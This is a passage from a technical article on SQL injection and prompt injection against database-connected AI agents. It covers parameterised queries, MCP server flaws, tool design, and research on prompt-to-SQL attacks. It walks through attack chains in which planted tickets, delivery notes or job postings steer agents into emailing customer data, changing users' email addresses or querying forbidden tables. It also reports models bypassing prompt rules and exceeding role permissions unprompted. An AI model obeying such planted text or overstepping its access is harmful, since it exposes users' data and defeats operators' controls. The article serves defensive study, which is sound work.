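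Even the network address can mislead, because the agents went through Arquivo.pt and the Education Department's log would probably show a Portuguese archive as the visitor. Payloads are also so common that a single one attracts little attention. Canada's signals intelligence agency called such requests an "ongoing feature of the online environment", according to *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026). Anthropic had reached two of the three companies in its July account, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

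The right response depends on why the agent wrote the attack. If it followed an injected instruction, the operator needs to limit what outside text can make it do. If a malicious user asked for the attack, the operator needs to close the account. If a test escaped its environment, it needs better isolation. If the model chose the attack itself, its developer has to change the training, and the operator has to restrict what the agent can reach until that works.

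The owner of the attacked site can't do any of this, but doesn't need to. A parameterised query closes the flaw in the site's code, whether the payload comes from a criminal, a tester or an agent comparing school counsellors. The gym needs a different fix, a check on who owns a reservation, which also works the same way for every caller. The attempt on the Education Department failed on 17 June, more than three months before Transluce told the Department that an agent had made it.

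## Why string-built queries keep appearing

Databases have supported parameterised queries for decades, and using one takes only a few extra keystrokes. Programmers still write string-built queries, including in the new MCP servers that connect agents to databases. Some are in a hurry or never learned the alternative. Others need to vary a part of the query that can't be a parameter.

### From 1998 to the current rankings

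Kerner's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) credits the first public discussion of SQL injection to the security researcher Jeff Forristal, who found it in December 1998 while writing about how to break into Windows servers. Few websites ran a full database server at the time. Many used simple Microsoft Access databases, and Forristal found that a visitor could "completely change the way SQL works".

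In 2004 MySQL, a database that many websites use, introduced prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries. By 2007 security specialists were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI issued this alert after attackers used SQL injection in a single file-transfer product to harm thousands of organisations.

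David C gives a more hopeful account, in which attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". The official rankings seem to contradict this. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, ranks the most dangerous ones each year. SQL injection is second in the current list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

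The two count different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that MITRE compiled its list from 39,080 CVE records. A CVE record is a numbered public notice of a flaw in a particular product, and it counts once however many websites run that product. The records in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* include SQL injection flaws in a WordPress donation plug-in and in Online Voting System 1.0, which probably has far fewer users.

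MITRE's list also shows how many of each weakness's records appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, which is a better guide to real attacks. SQL injection has four such records. Command injection, which targets the operating system's command line, has 20, although it is seven places lower on the list.

OWASP's method is closer to what David C had in mind. For *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), OWASP used contributors' test results for more than 2.8 million applications to count how many had a given flaw at least once. Injection flaws as a group fell from third place to fifth. They still have more CVE records than any other group, but OWASP describes SQL injection in particular as "low frequency/high impact".

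David C is therefore probably right about established websites, though neither list gives the share of websites with the flaw. The remark applies much less to new software that hasn't been through a decade of breaches, and most MCP servers are less than two years old.

### Why programmers still join strings

CISA and the FBI blame developers' inattention. That explains some cases. Here are two ways to write the shop's order search in Python, the first string-built and the second parameterised:

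```
cursor.execute(f"SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = '{surname}'")
cursor.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark is the placeholder. The two lines are almost the same length, so laziness alone can't explain why programmers write the first. The first line needs only ordinary Python, but the second needs the placeholder rules of a particular database library, which vary between libraries. In Java the safe version is noticeably longer, because the programmer usually writes a separate line for each value.

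Both lines also find Smith's order. A programmer who tests the code with a few ordinary names will see no difference, and the string-built version may run for years before a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, breaks it or an attacker exploits it.

Even an attentive programmer runs into trouble with table and column names. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for one of these names, because the database needs the names to work out the query's structure. *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* points out that the same restriction applies to the column used for sorting. If the shop's staff can click a heading to sort orders by date or by surname, the programmer has to put the column name into the text of the query.

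Code can safely insert a name into a query if it first compares the name with a fixed list of permitted names and rejects everything else. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists such allow-lists third among its defences, with prepared statements first. The resulting code still looks like a string-built query. One MCP server, whose code appears on Glama's *sqlite explorer* page, uses a parameterised query to check that a requested table exists, then joins the table's name into the next statement. This is reasonable because only the name of an existing table reaches that statement. But a programmer who copies the second statement without the check introduces a vulnerability.

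Search forms with optional filters are another source of string-built queries. If staff can search by surname, date and status in any combination, there are eight possible queries, counting the one with no filter. With ten optional filters there are 1,024. That is too many to write by hand, so the program assembles each query from pieces. It can do this safely if each piece is fixed text with a placeholder and the program collects the values in a separate list, in the right order. Keeping track of that list takes some work, which a programmer who is already joining pieces of text can avoid by putting the values directly into the text.

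Lists of values cause similar trouble, because the number of placeholders has to match the number of items. The flaw in the WordPress donation plug-in was in a parameter named donation_ids, whose name suggests such a list. According to the record, the plug-in neither escaped the parameter properly nor prepared the query sufficiently.

Finally, programmers copy code that works. Tutorial examples have to be short and easy to follow, so their writers may leave out safety measures and expect readers to add them later. Language models learn from the same material. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding Security Risks in AI-Generated Code* uses string-built SQL as its example of an unsafe pattern that a model may repeat if the pattern appears often enough in open-source code.

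### A reference server and its copies

A reference implementation is example code that a company publishes to show other developers how to build something, so they are likely to copy it. Anthropic published one for connecting agents to SQLite, a small database system that keeps a whole database in a single file.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a SQL injection flaw in an MCP server. Trend Micro found that the code joined unchecked user input into a SQL statement, which Python's SQLite library then executed. It recommends using placeholders instead.

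The line of code that Trend Micro marks as vulnerable differs slightly from that description, because it takes a complete query from the tool call and sends it to the database. The server was designed to work this way. According to PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server*, three of its six main tools accept a whole SQL statement, for reading data, changing data and creating tables. With such a tool, the agent can do the joining before the server receives anything. If the agent has to save a customer's message, it may write the message straight into the SQL, and the server then cannot separate the customer's words from the rest of the query.

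Trend Micro's replacement code lets the caller send values separately from the query, but a caller can still leave them in it. The code also rejects any query containing a semicolon, to stop an attacker from adding a second statement. If the customer's message is still inside the query, a harmless semicolon in the message will cause the query to be rejected, much as the textbook's letters-and-digits check rejected the name O'Brien.

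Trend Micro illustrates the danger with a support desk that keeps its tickets in the database. Here SQL injection comes first and plants the text that later steers the agent:

1. An attacker submits a ticket through the public web form. The message contains a fragment of SQL.
2. The database executes the fragment, which creates a second ticket. This one contains an instruction for an AI system, and its status is already "open".
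3. A support engineer or an automated process later asks an agent to work through the open tickets.
4. The agent reads the instruction and follows it, using its email tool to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

The second ticket is a stored prompt injection. An attacker could have put the same instruction in an ordinary ticket, without any SQL, and a parameterised query would have stored it unchanged. The SQL injection also let the attacker control the ticket's status. In Trend Micro's example, a filter may check pending tickets for prompt injection, but a ticket created as open skips that filter. The agent also treats open tickets as more trustworthy, on the assumption that somebody has already dealt with them.

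This is a worked example, and Trend Micro doesn't report that anyone has carried out the attack. The attack works only if the agent has an email tool and access to customer data, and the model follows the planted instruction.

Anthropic had archived the repository on 29 May 2025, so it stayed online but no longer received updates. Trend Micro reported the flaw privately on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration. At the time of Trend Micro's account, no patch was planned, and developers had forked or copied the server more than 5,000 times.

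Trend Micro thinks many of those copies are probably in production, but gives no evidence. Developers can make these copies, called forks, with one click on GitHub, perhaps to study the code or suggest a change, and some forks never run. The number of vulnerable systems could be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

A patch would have given owners of existing copies a fix to apply, and new readers would not have learned the same mistake from the archived version. Anthropic's position is still understandable, because a patch would not have reached those copies automatically and, as Trend Micro acknowledges, the code carried a clear notice that it was not for production use. Datadog Security Labs also found a SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's archived reference server for PostgreSQL.

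### Flaws in other database servers

The problem extends beyond reference code. Akamai, a web and security services company, examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool that used AI. Its results, presented in 2026, included serious vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products.

The clearest case of string-building was in the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server checked each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and inspected queries before running them. But one tool also accepted a database name, which the code placed in front of the query without checking it. An attacker could put SQL in the name, and the inspection didn't catch it because it covered only the first part of the combined text.

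Database and table names are part of a query's structure, so programmers generally have to join strings to put one into a query. The Doris developers protected the query, the obvious target, but missed a small argument passed with it. Akamai contacted Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December.

The other two cases have less to do with string-building. The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted whole queries and could run without requiring a login. It checked only that each query began with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data. The flaw received 10.0, the highest possible severity score. StarTree, the company behind the server, added a login option two weeks after Akamai contacted it, but Akamai says the underlying SQL flaw remains in the code. A server for Alibaba's database service let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of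 the database's tables without logging in, and Alibaba decided not to fix it.

Akamai's findings show that string-built queries occur in official, widely used MCP servers, but not that they are typical of them. Akamai calls the three servers "representative samples of a broader problem", but three out of about 300 is only 1%, and Akamai doesn't give a total for lesser flaws or estimate how many its tool missed.

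Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (April 2026) is a vulnerability record for a different SQLite server, a small package by an independent developer. The server has a function that exports data to a file, and an attacker could execute SQL by manipulating the output file's name. The name evidently ended up in a SQL statement, though few programmers would think of a file name as database input.

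GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Sqlite-Mcp package* (2026) recommends applying the available fix, but Snyk reports that the developer had added it to the source code without publishing a new version of the package. Anyone who installed the package in the usual way would still have got the flaw. Snyk puts the likelihood of exploitation at 0.04%, so this record is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of danger to many people.

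### How often models write string-built queries

Language models write a growing share of this code. In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of the code developers commit, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). If models usually wrote string-built queries, the flaw would spread quickly.

Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, found that models avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tests, failing about one in six. This was one of their better results, as they passed only 15% of the tests for cross-site scripting and 56% of tests across all types of flaw. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gave 82% for SQL injection and said that such figures had "barely budged" since 2025.

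Tenzai, a security company that builds an AI hacking agent, got a very different result in December 2025 when it asked five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to each build the same three web applications. The prompts did not ask for secure code. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, but no exploitable SQL injection. In a talk summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026), the researchers say the agents "consistently used parameterized queries".

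The agents were generally careless. Each of the five built an application that an attacker could use to send requests to any address, and four of the applications let customers order a negative number of items.

Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two results. If each application contained just one query, with a 17% chance of being unsafe, the chance of Tenzai finding no unsafe query in 15 applications would be about 6% (0.83^15). Real applications have many more queries, and with ten in each, the chance falls to less than one in a billion. This calculation understates the chance because it treats the queries as independent, whereas an agent that uses parameterised queries once will probably keep doing so.

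The tests gave models different tasks. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes Veracode's method, in which a model fills a gap in existing code that can be completed safely or unsafely. Every task therefore gives the model a chance to make the mistake, and the existing code may influence its choice. Tenzai's agents started from scratch with a specified set of technologies and could use whatever protection those technologies offered.

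Veracode and Tenzai also differ in what they count as a failure. Veracode uses static analysis, which examines code without running it and can flag a string-built query even if no outsider can get text into it. Tenzai used scanners too, but it also attacked the running applications, and people checked every finding. Its count of zero means it found no SQL injection flaw that an attacker could exploit. That doesn't by itself rule out a harmless string-built query in the code.

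Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) shows how much this matters. A researcher at Invicti, another company that sells security scanners, had various models generate 20,656 web applications and ran several static analysis tools on them. The researcher then checked a few dozen of the most serious warnings by hand, and only a handful were real. The researcher found far fewer cases of SQL injection than expected, though Invicti doesn't give a rate.

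Scanners can also make code look safer than it is. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three methods for making models write safer code and found that static analysis overstated the security of the results by a factor of 7 to 21, partly because between 37% and 60% of the "secure" programs didn't work. A program that never sends its query can't have SQL injection, and a scanner may rate it secure. Veracode's 17% could therefore overstate or understate the rate of real flaws.

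The choice of models also affects the results. Veracode's figure is an average over many models, some of them small, while Tenzai tested five leading commercial agents. The programming language may matter too. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* gives overall pass rates of 63% for Python and about 30% for Java, although these cover all the flaws tested, not just SQL injection.

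Tenzai's test is the better guide to ordinary web applications built by a leading coding agent. It resembles the work such agents do, and Invicti's much larger collection supports the same conclusion. Veracode's figure is more relevant when a model fills a gap in existing code, particularly if that code already joins strings.

Neither test provides much evidence about the mistake in the Doris server. Tenzai's researchers think agents avoid SQL injection because the standard protection is well defined and built into the tools. That protection covers values but not the names of databases, tables or columns, which a program that lets an agent explore a database has to handle all the time. If the researchers are right, models will make the O'Brien mistake less and less often, and the remaining string-built queries will increasingly be in places where a placeholder can't go.

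## What a parameterised query guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

A parameterised query is safe because the database works out the query's structure before it uses any values. For the same reason, a placeholder can't stand for a table's name.

### Parse, bind, execute

Before running a command, a database has to parse it, which means reading the text, working out its structure and checking that the tables and columns exist. The *Overview* chapter of PostgreSQL's manual describes two ways for a program to send a query. In the simpler one, the program sends a single string, which the database parses and runs at once. The database therefore also parses any surname joined into the string, as it did with O'Brien's.

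The other way divides the work into three steps. Suppose the shop's server has to look up an order by its number. The programmer writes a template, in which `$1` is PostgreSQL's notation for a placeholder:

```
SELECT status, delivery_note FROM orders WHERE order_number = $1
```

1. *Parse.* The program sends the template. The database parses it and keeps the result, a prepared statement. From now on the structure doesn't change: the query reads two columns of the orders table and compares the order number with one value, which is still missing.
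2. *Bind.* The program sends the order number separately, and the database attaches it to the placeholder.
3. *Execute.* The database runs the query and returns the matching rows.

The value arrives after the database has parsed the query, so the database never reads it as SQL. Messages include their length, so the database finds the end of the value by counting bytes rather than looking for a closing quotation mark, and it treats an apostrophe like any other byte.

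Each placeholder also has a data type, which the programmer declares or the database infers from the context, according to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* documentation. If the placeholder for an order number takes only whole numbers, the database rejects a value such as "side gate".

The guarantee still holds in two cases on that page that look like exceptions. Before running a query, the database plans how to run it, for instance whether to use an index or read the whole table, and it may put the actual values into the plan. It builds the plan from a structure it has already parsed, so a value can affect how fast the query runs but not its structure. If somebody has altered one of the tables since the first parse, the database may also parse the template again, still without the values.

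Some client libraries are an exception. They accept placeholders but escape the values themselves and insert them into the query text before sending it to the database. The programmer's code looks the same, but the protection depends on the library escaping values correctly.

### The guarantee, stated exactly

If a programmer fixes the text of a query in advance, and outside text reaches the database only as bound values, no value can change the structure of that query. A value can't add a command, bring in another table or remove a condition. It can still affect which rows match or, in a query that writes data, what the database stores.

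OWASP says that with parameterised queries the database will "always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user types. It also says that an attacker can't change "the intent of a query", which slightly overstates the guarantee. The shop may intend the lookup to show customers only their own orders, but the template above doesn't include that restriction, so the database can't enforce it.

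The guarantee doesn't depend on who or what produced the value. A customer can type it, a barcode scanner can read it, or a model can write it after following instructions in a hostile delivery note. In each case the database receives the value for a placeholder in a query it has already parsed, so nobody has to judge whether the value looks malicious.

A parameterised query protects an agent without relying on the model to refuse an attack. In the TicketOracle experiment, the same attack succeeded ten times out of ten on one model and never on another. If those models could only supply a bound order number, neither could change the structure of the query. Willison rejects the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. An attacker can keep trying, and over 100 independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%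 (1 − 0.99^100). Programmers do forget to bind values, but Willison points out that correcting the mistake restores the full protection.

The guarantee applies to one query at a time. A surname containing a fragment of SQL can enter the customer table safely as a bound value, but if another program later inserts it into a query built as a string, the database will parse it as SQL. The same can happen inside a stored procedure, which is SQL that the database keeps and programs run by name. OWASP rates stored procedures as highly as prepared statements, provided they don't build new queries from the values they receive.

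### Binding is different from escaping and filtering

Escaping is meant to make a value safe to join into a query by marking its special characters. The usual way to escape the apostrophe in O'Brien is to double it, so the database reads the pair as one apostrophe inside the value. The database still parses the value as part of the query, so the escaping has to match exactly how that database reads text.

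According to PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions*, an older escaping function "might give the wrong results" in a program that uses several connections, because it has no information about the connection it is preparing text for, including the character encoding. A newer function takes the connection into account. OWASP "strongly discourages" escaping as a main defence and does not guarantee that it will stop every attack.

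Programmers may also protect only text values, which Oracle's *MySQL 8.0 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.0* lists as a common mistake. They may leave an order number unprotected because they expect it to contain only digits. A string-built query normally has no quotation marks around a number, so an attacker can add SQL there without typing an apostrophe, and doubling apostrophes doesn't prevent it. Binding treats text and numbers in the same way.

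Escaping a value and then binding it is also a mistake. PostgreSQL's manual calls this "neither necessary nor correct". If the server doubles the apostrophe in O'Brien and then binds the name, the database searches for a surname with two apostrophes and doesn't find the customer.

Filtering rejects values that look like an attack, but ordinary English shares many words with SQL. A customer might write "drop the parcel at the side gate or select a neighbour", which contains three SQL keywords. A filter strict enough to catch every attack would reject a lot of delivery notes, while a looser one lets attackers look for wording its programmer didn't expect. Narisetty and colleagues draw a general lesson from SQL injection, which was cured by fixing the query structure rather than by getting better at recognising malicious queries.

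OWASP still recommends checking values, even bound ones, as a second defence. A server that expects a six-digit order number can reject anything else before it reaches the database. But OWASP warns that a value that passes the check isn't necessarily safe to join into a string. For example, O'Brien is a valid surname, but its apostrophe can end a quoted SQL string early.

### An order-lookup tool in four designs

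How much an agent's operator gains from binding depends on what the model can send. Suppose Smith logs in and asks about order 441700. The shop could have built the lookup tool in any of these ways:

| Tool | What the model sends | What the server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-query tool | A complete SQL query | Passes it to the database |
| Filter tool | A condition, such as `order_number = 441700` | Joins it to the end of a fixed query |
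| Order-number tool | The number 441700 | Binds it to a placeholder |
| Session tool | The number 441700 | Binds it, and also binds Smith's customer number from the login session |

To compare them, we assume that a hostile delivery note has steered the model into sending whatever the attacker wants. We also assume that the server's account can read every table and change the orders, which is more than a lookup needs.

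With the whole-query tool, the steered model can do anything the database account is permitted to do. It can read the staff table, collect every customer's address, and mark orders as delivered or delete them. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool of this kind, which accepts one or more SQL statements at once. Such a tool is reasonable for an administrator working on a database, but it would be a poor choice for a shop's public chat window.

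The attacker doesn't need to know SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe work by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot whose database account could run any kind of statement on any table. An outsider could ask in plain English for a table's contents, and the model would write the query.

The filter tool looks much narrower, because the programmer has already chosen the table and the columns:

```
"SELECT status, delivery_note FROM orders WHERE " + condition
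```

But this is a string-built query, and the database parses whatever the model puts after WHERE, so the filter tool is almost as open for reading data as the whole-query tool. A steered model can send a condition that is true of every order and get all the shop's delivery notes. It can also reach other tables, even though the template names only one, because SQL allows a condition to contain its own query.

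Whether a steered model can also change data depends partly on how the server sends the query. PostgreSQL's basic function for running a command accepts several commands in one string, so the model might add a second command that deletes orders. The function that takes values separately from the command text accepts only one command, a limit that PostgreSQL's manual describes as an extra defence against SQL injection.

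Binding can't secure the filter tool as it stands, because a condition is part of a query's structure. If the server bound the whole condition to a placeholder, the database would treat it as text and wouldn't make the comparison it describes. To use binding, the programmer has to write a fixed set of conditions in the code, each with a placeholder for its value.

The order-number tool does this for a single condition. Google's MCP Toolbox, which offers database queries to agents as tools, includes a ready-made version, documented in *postgres-sql*. The developer writes the SQL in advance, and the model supplies only the values, which in Google's example are an airline and a flight number. The Toolbox then runs the SQL as a prepared statement.

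A steered model can't use the shop's order-number tool to read the staff table or delete anything, but it can look up any order, any number of times. OWASP describes this problem without mentioning AI, as an attacker replacing one valid value with another to reach a record that the application is allowed to read but the attacker isn't.

The order chatbot mentioned earlier had this flaw. Its order numbers consisted of three fixed letters and six digits, so there were a million possible numbers. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the chatbot did not limit how many lookups a person could make and would give out the shipping details of several orders at once. Even at one lookup a second, somebody could try every number in under twelve days.

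The session tool adds a second condition:

```
SELECT status, delivery_note FROM orders
WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

The model supplies the order number, and the server takes the customer number from Smith's login session. If the steered model supplies O'Brien's order number, the database returns nothing because no row has both that order number and Smith's customer number. Even if the model tries all million order numbers, it will get only Smith's orders.

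This protection depends on where the second value comes from. If the tool had a customer-number field for the model to fill in, a steered model could put O'Brien's number there. The SQL could be identical in both cases, so a programmer who reviewed only the query would miss the difference.

Google's Toolbox has a feature for this, which its documentation page *Tools* calls "authenticated parameters". The Toolbox fills these in from the user's ID token, a digital record of the login, and the tool call has no field for them. Google's *AuthSources* also describes a simpler option, in which the Toolbox only checks that the user has a valid login before running a tool. With that check alone, a logged-in Smith could still ask for O'Brien's order. Google Cloud recommends combining a pre-written query with the user's credentials in a way that is "opaque to the foundation model", meaning that the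 model plays no part in the authentication.

Oracle's MCP server for databases works toward the same end by passing the logged-in user's identity into the database session, where a developer's SQL can refer to it. The database can then distinguish the account running the query from the person the query is for, which the shop's database in the original example could not do. Passing the identity doesn't restrict anything by itself, because a query or a rule in the database still has to use it to select the rows.

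A steered model can still do some harm with the session tool. Someone who sent Smith a gift could have put hostile instructions in the delivery note. When Smith asks about the parcel, the model could look up Smith's other orders and, if it also has an email tool, send the details to the attacker. The session tool also protects much less when a member of staff logs in. A support worker may be allowed to see every order, so an agent working under that login can too.

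### Names need a fixed list

A programmer who has learned to bind everything might also try a placeholder for the name of the column that the shop's staff sort by. The database would treat the name as a text value, identical for every row, and typically return the orders unsorted. A placeholder for a table name usually causes a syntax error. In either case, the programmer is likely to go back to building the query by joining strings.

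An allow-list is safest when the name that enters the query comes from the program's own code. In Python, such a list might look like this:

```
columns = {"date": "order_date", "surname": "surname"}
sort_column = columns[requested]
```

The model sends the word `date`, and the program looks it up in a list and puts its own text, `order_date`, in the query. If the model sends anything that isn't on the list, the program stops with an error. The model's text never enters the query. MITRE describes the same method using fixed branches in the code. For sort direction, OWASP suggests a simpler method in which the program converts the request to true or false, then adds `ASC` or `DESC` to the query accordingly.

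Agents that explore a database need many such names, and Google's Toolbox provides "template parameters" for them. The Toolbox inserts these into the SQL before it prepares the statement, so the database parses them as SQL. *Tools* warns that they are "prone to SQL injections" and advises developers to always provide a list of allowed values. The list is optional, though, and Google omits it from its own example of a tool that reads any table the model specifies.

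The Toolbox can also escape a name, and PostgreSQL has a function for this. Escaping makes the database read the whole text as a single name, which prevents SQL injection if it works correctly. But it doesn't limit which name the model can choose, and a steered model can still query the staff table if the server's account has access to it. Checking that the table exists has the same weakness, so a list of allowed names has to leave out tables that the agent shouldn't read.

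OWASP goes further and considers letting users choose tables at all a sign of poor design, and it recommends a rewrite where there is time. That is good advice for the shop's chat window, but it can't apply to an agent whose job is to explore a database. OWASP also warns against using one general list for every query, because a name can then appear in a query where the programmer never meant to allow it. A list that is safe for a tool that reads tables could cause data loss in a tool that empties them.

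### A valid value can still do harm

Binding does not check whether a value is appropriate, so a bound value can still do harm. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a refund tool that binds the order number and the amount, and takes the customer's identity from the session. Smith is due £5 for a damaged box. A model steered by a hostile note could send £5,000 instead, and the database would record it, because £5,000 is a valid amount and Smith is entitled to a refund.

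The server has to check the amount against a rule, such as the price of the order. *Tools* describes minimum and maximum values that a developer can set for each number. These limits would catch the £5,000 but not a £50 refund on a £60 order. To check the smaller refund, the server needs information about what it is for, which a fixed limit in a configuration file can't supply.

Limiting the database account's privileges reduces the data that a faulty query can expose. MySQL's *Secure Client Programming* advises programmers to accept data values only through placeholders and, separately, to give an application no privileges it doesn't need. OWASP suggests giving the account access to a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) instead of the table itself. A view of the orders could leave out addresses and payment details, so that a programmer's mistake in the order-number tool wouldn't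 expose them. But an ordinary view shows the same rows to everyone who uses the account, so it doesn't replace the check on whose order it is.

### Text that is safe in the database and unsafe in the prompt

When a customer places an order, the shop's web form uses a parameterised query to save the delivery note. The database stores the note exactly as the customer typed it, including any apostrophes, fragments of SQL and instructions addressed to an AI system. MySQL's *Prepared Statements* presents this as a benefit, because values can contain quotation marks without special treatment. This is the right behaviour, because a database shouldn't alter a name like O'Brien or a customer's delivery directions.

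Later, the session tool fetches the note and the shop's software adds it to the model's prompt. The database kept the note separate from its commands, but that separation ends once the note is in the prompt, and the model may follow the note as an instruction.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives an example in which an agent asked to summarise a shop's products reads a hostile product description from the database and deletes a table. Parameterised queries could have saved and fetched that description correctly. The deletion needed a separate query, which the agent could send only because it had a tool that would run it. With a tool that only looks up a product by its number, the description could still have steered the model towards deleting the table, but the model would have had no means of doing so.

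Some attacks need no tool call beyond the legitimate query that retrieves the planted text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attacker who plants a single sentence in a database of job postings, telling the model that there are no jobs. When a user later asks about jobs, the chatbot repeats this, which makes the service useless to that user. None of the four designs of the order tool would prevent a similar attack in which a delivery note makes the assistant tell Smith that the parcel is lost.

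The surest way to stop stored text from steering a model is never to show it to the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that writes a query but never sees the result. Ordinary software analyses and displays the result instead, so text in the database can't influence any model. But the agent also can't check whether the result answers the question, or write a better query if it doesn't.

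A simpler option for the shop is to leave the delivery note out of its order lookup query. The order's status comes from a short list that the shop wrote, so an outsider can't put an instruction there. The loss seems small, because most customers only want to know where their parcel is. A customer who wants to check that the courier has the directions to the side gate would have to read the note on an ordinary web page.

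### Nothing to bind in a query that the model writes

Binding prevents values from changing a query's structure, but a model that writes the whole query also writes that structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore consider prepared statements necessary for values that users control, but "insufficient" when a model generates the structure.

A server can still prepare the model's query before running it, but this adds no protection because the database parses exactly what the model wrote, including any values. MySQL's manual has a harmless example of preparation without binding, in which a script joins a table's name into a string and then prepares the string. Someone auditing the script for prepared statements would find one, even though the database parsed the name as part of the query.

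Trend Micro's replacement code for the SQLite server has the same limitation. Its ban on semicolons prevents a second command, but a single command can delete every order in the table.

One defence is to replace whole-query tools with pre-written queries wherever possible. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. The seriousness of this problem depends on the agent. The shop's customers ask a few kinds of question, and a programmer can write a query for each in an afternoon. An analyst who wants to know whether late deliveries in Leeds increased after a change of courier needs a query that nobody has written yet. An agent for that analyst has to write its own SQL, so its operator has to limit what the database will run.

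## Restricting queries that the model writes itself

Developers call an agent like the Leeds analyst's a text-to-SQL assistant. The user types a question in plain English, and the model writes the query itself, using a description of the database's tables.

The easiest way to restrict these queries is to put the rules in the prompt, but models often break them.

### Rules written in the prompt

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues coined the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) for a prompt injection that makes a model write a harmful query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues expanded the study in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a 2025 software engineering conference paper. They built a job site with a chatbot using LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software, and repeated the attacks on a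 version built with another framework, LlamaIndex. This is the chatbot mentioned earlier, whose database account could run any command. LangChain's standard prompt contained no security rules, so a visitor could have the chatbot delete a table.

The researchers then added two rules. The first forbade any command that changes the database. The model refused when they told it to ignore the rule, but complied when they reworded the request. The second rule limited each answer to data about the person asking, and the site's software put that person's user ID in the prompt. A visitor could get around this rule by claiming to be somebody else. Both attacks worked in all 20 trials.

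The user number in the prompt was correct, but the database never used it to select rows, so the protection depended on the model giving the number more weight than the visitor's claim. Park's test assistant in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* had the same weakness. Two separate prompts barred access to certain tables, and false context in the chat bypassed both.

Pedro's group also tested stored prompt injection. In the simpler attack, the job posting described earlier made the chatbot tell other visitors there were no jobs. This worked every time on a chatbot that ran one query per question, and in 60% of trials on one that could run several. In every trial, a more complex posting made the second kind of chatbot change another user's email address and then answer the visitor's question normally, so nothing looked wrong. Whoever controls the new address can reset the account's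 password.

Five of the seven models the researchers tried could run both kinds of chatbot reliably: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna. All the attacks worked on all five, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 made mistakes in the last one. They changed the email address, but then either mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the change without ever answering. These models date from 2023, so the results are out of date. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack, but in *Words Become SQL*, a magazine article about the same work, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) call that resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation".

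The problem persists with newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted SQL in database fields and ran one open-source data agent with four different models. Out of 25 attacks, 12 succeeded with GPT-5.2, 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so not every success involved serious harm. Developers have since released stronger models.

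Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, put a job role's permissions in the prompt and asked ordinary questions, some of which needed data outside those permissions. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% to 17.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.9% to 13.3%. Several smaller open models broke them more than 60% of the time on the harder datasets.

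These rates overstate how much data would leak, because they include cases where the model should have refused but answered a slightly different question using permitted columns. Such answers could mislead the user but don't expose forbidden data. With GPT-5-mini on one dataset, they made up about two thirds of the violations. In the other third, about 4.5% of all questions, the model tried to query a column that the user's role wasn't allowed to read.

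An operator could try leaving forbidden columns out of the description that the model reads. Fei and Yang tested this on five models. The violation rate fell by only 4 to 13 percentage points for four of them, and rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini. The models often guessed the missing names correctly, and some names are easy to guess, such as email in a customer table.

### Two limits that held in real applications

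Pedro and colleagues tested five open-source applications written by other people, which they installed on their own machines. Two security analysts had up to three hours to attack each one. The sample is small, and two of the five applications came from the same code repository.

All five were vulnerable to at least one attack. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. The researchers also trained a small model to write attacks automatically, and it succeeded in 11 of the 23, nine of them against GPT-3.5. An attacker with such a tool can make many attempts with little effort.

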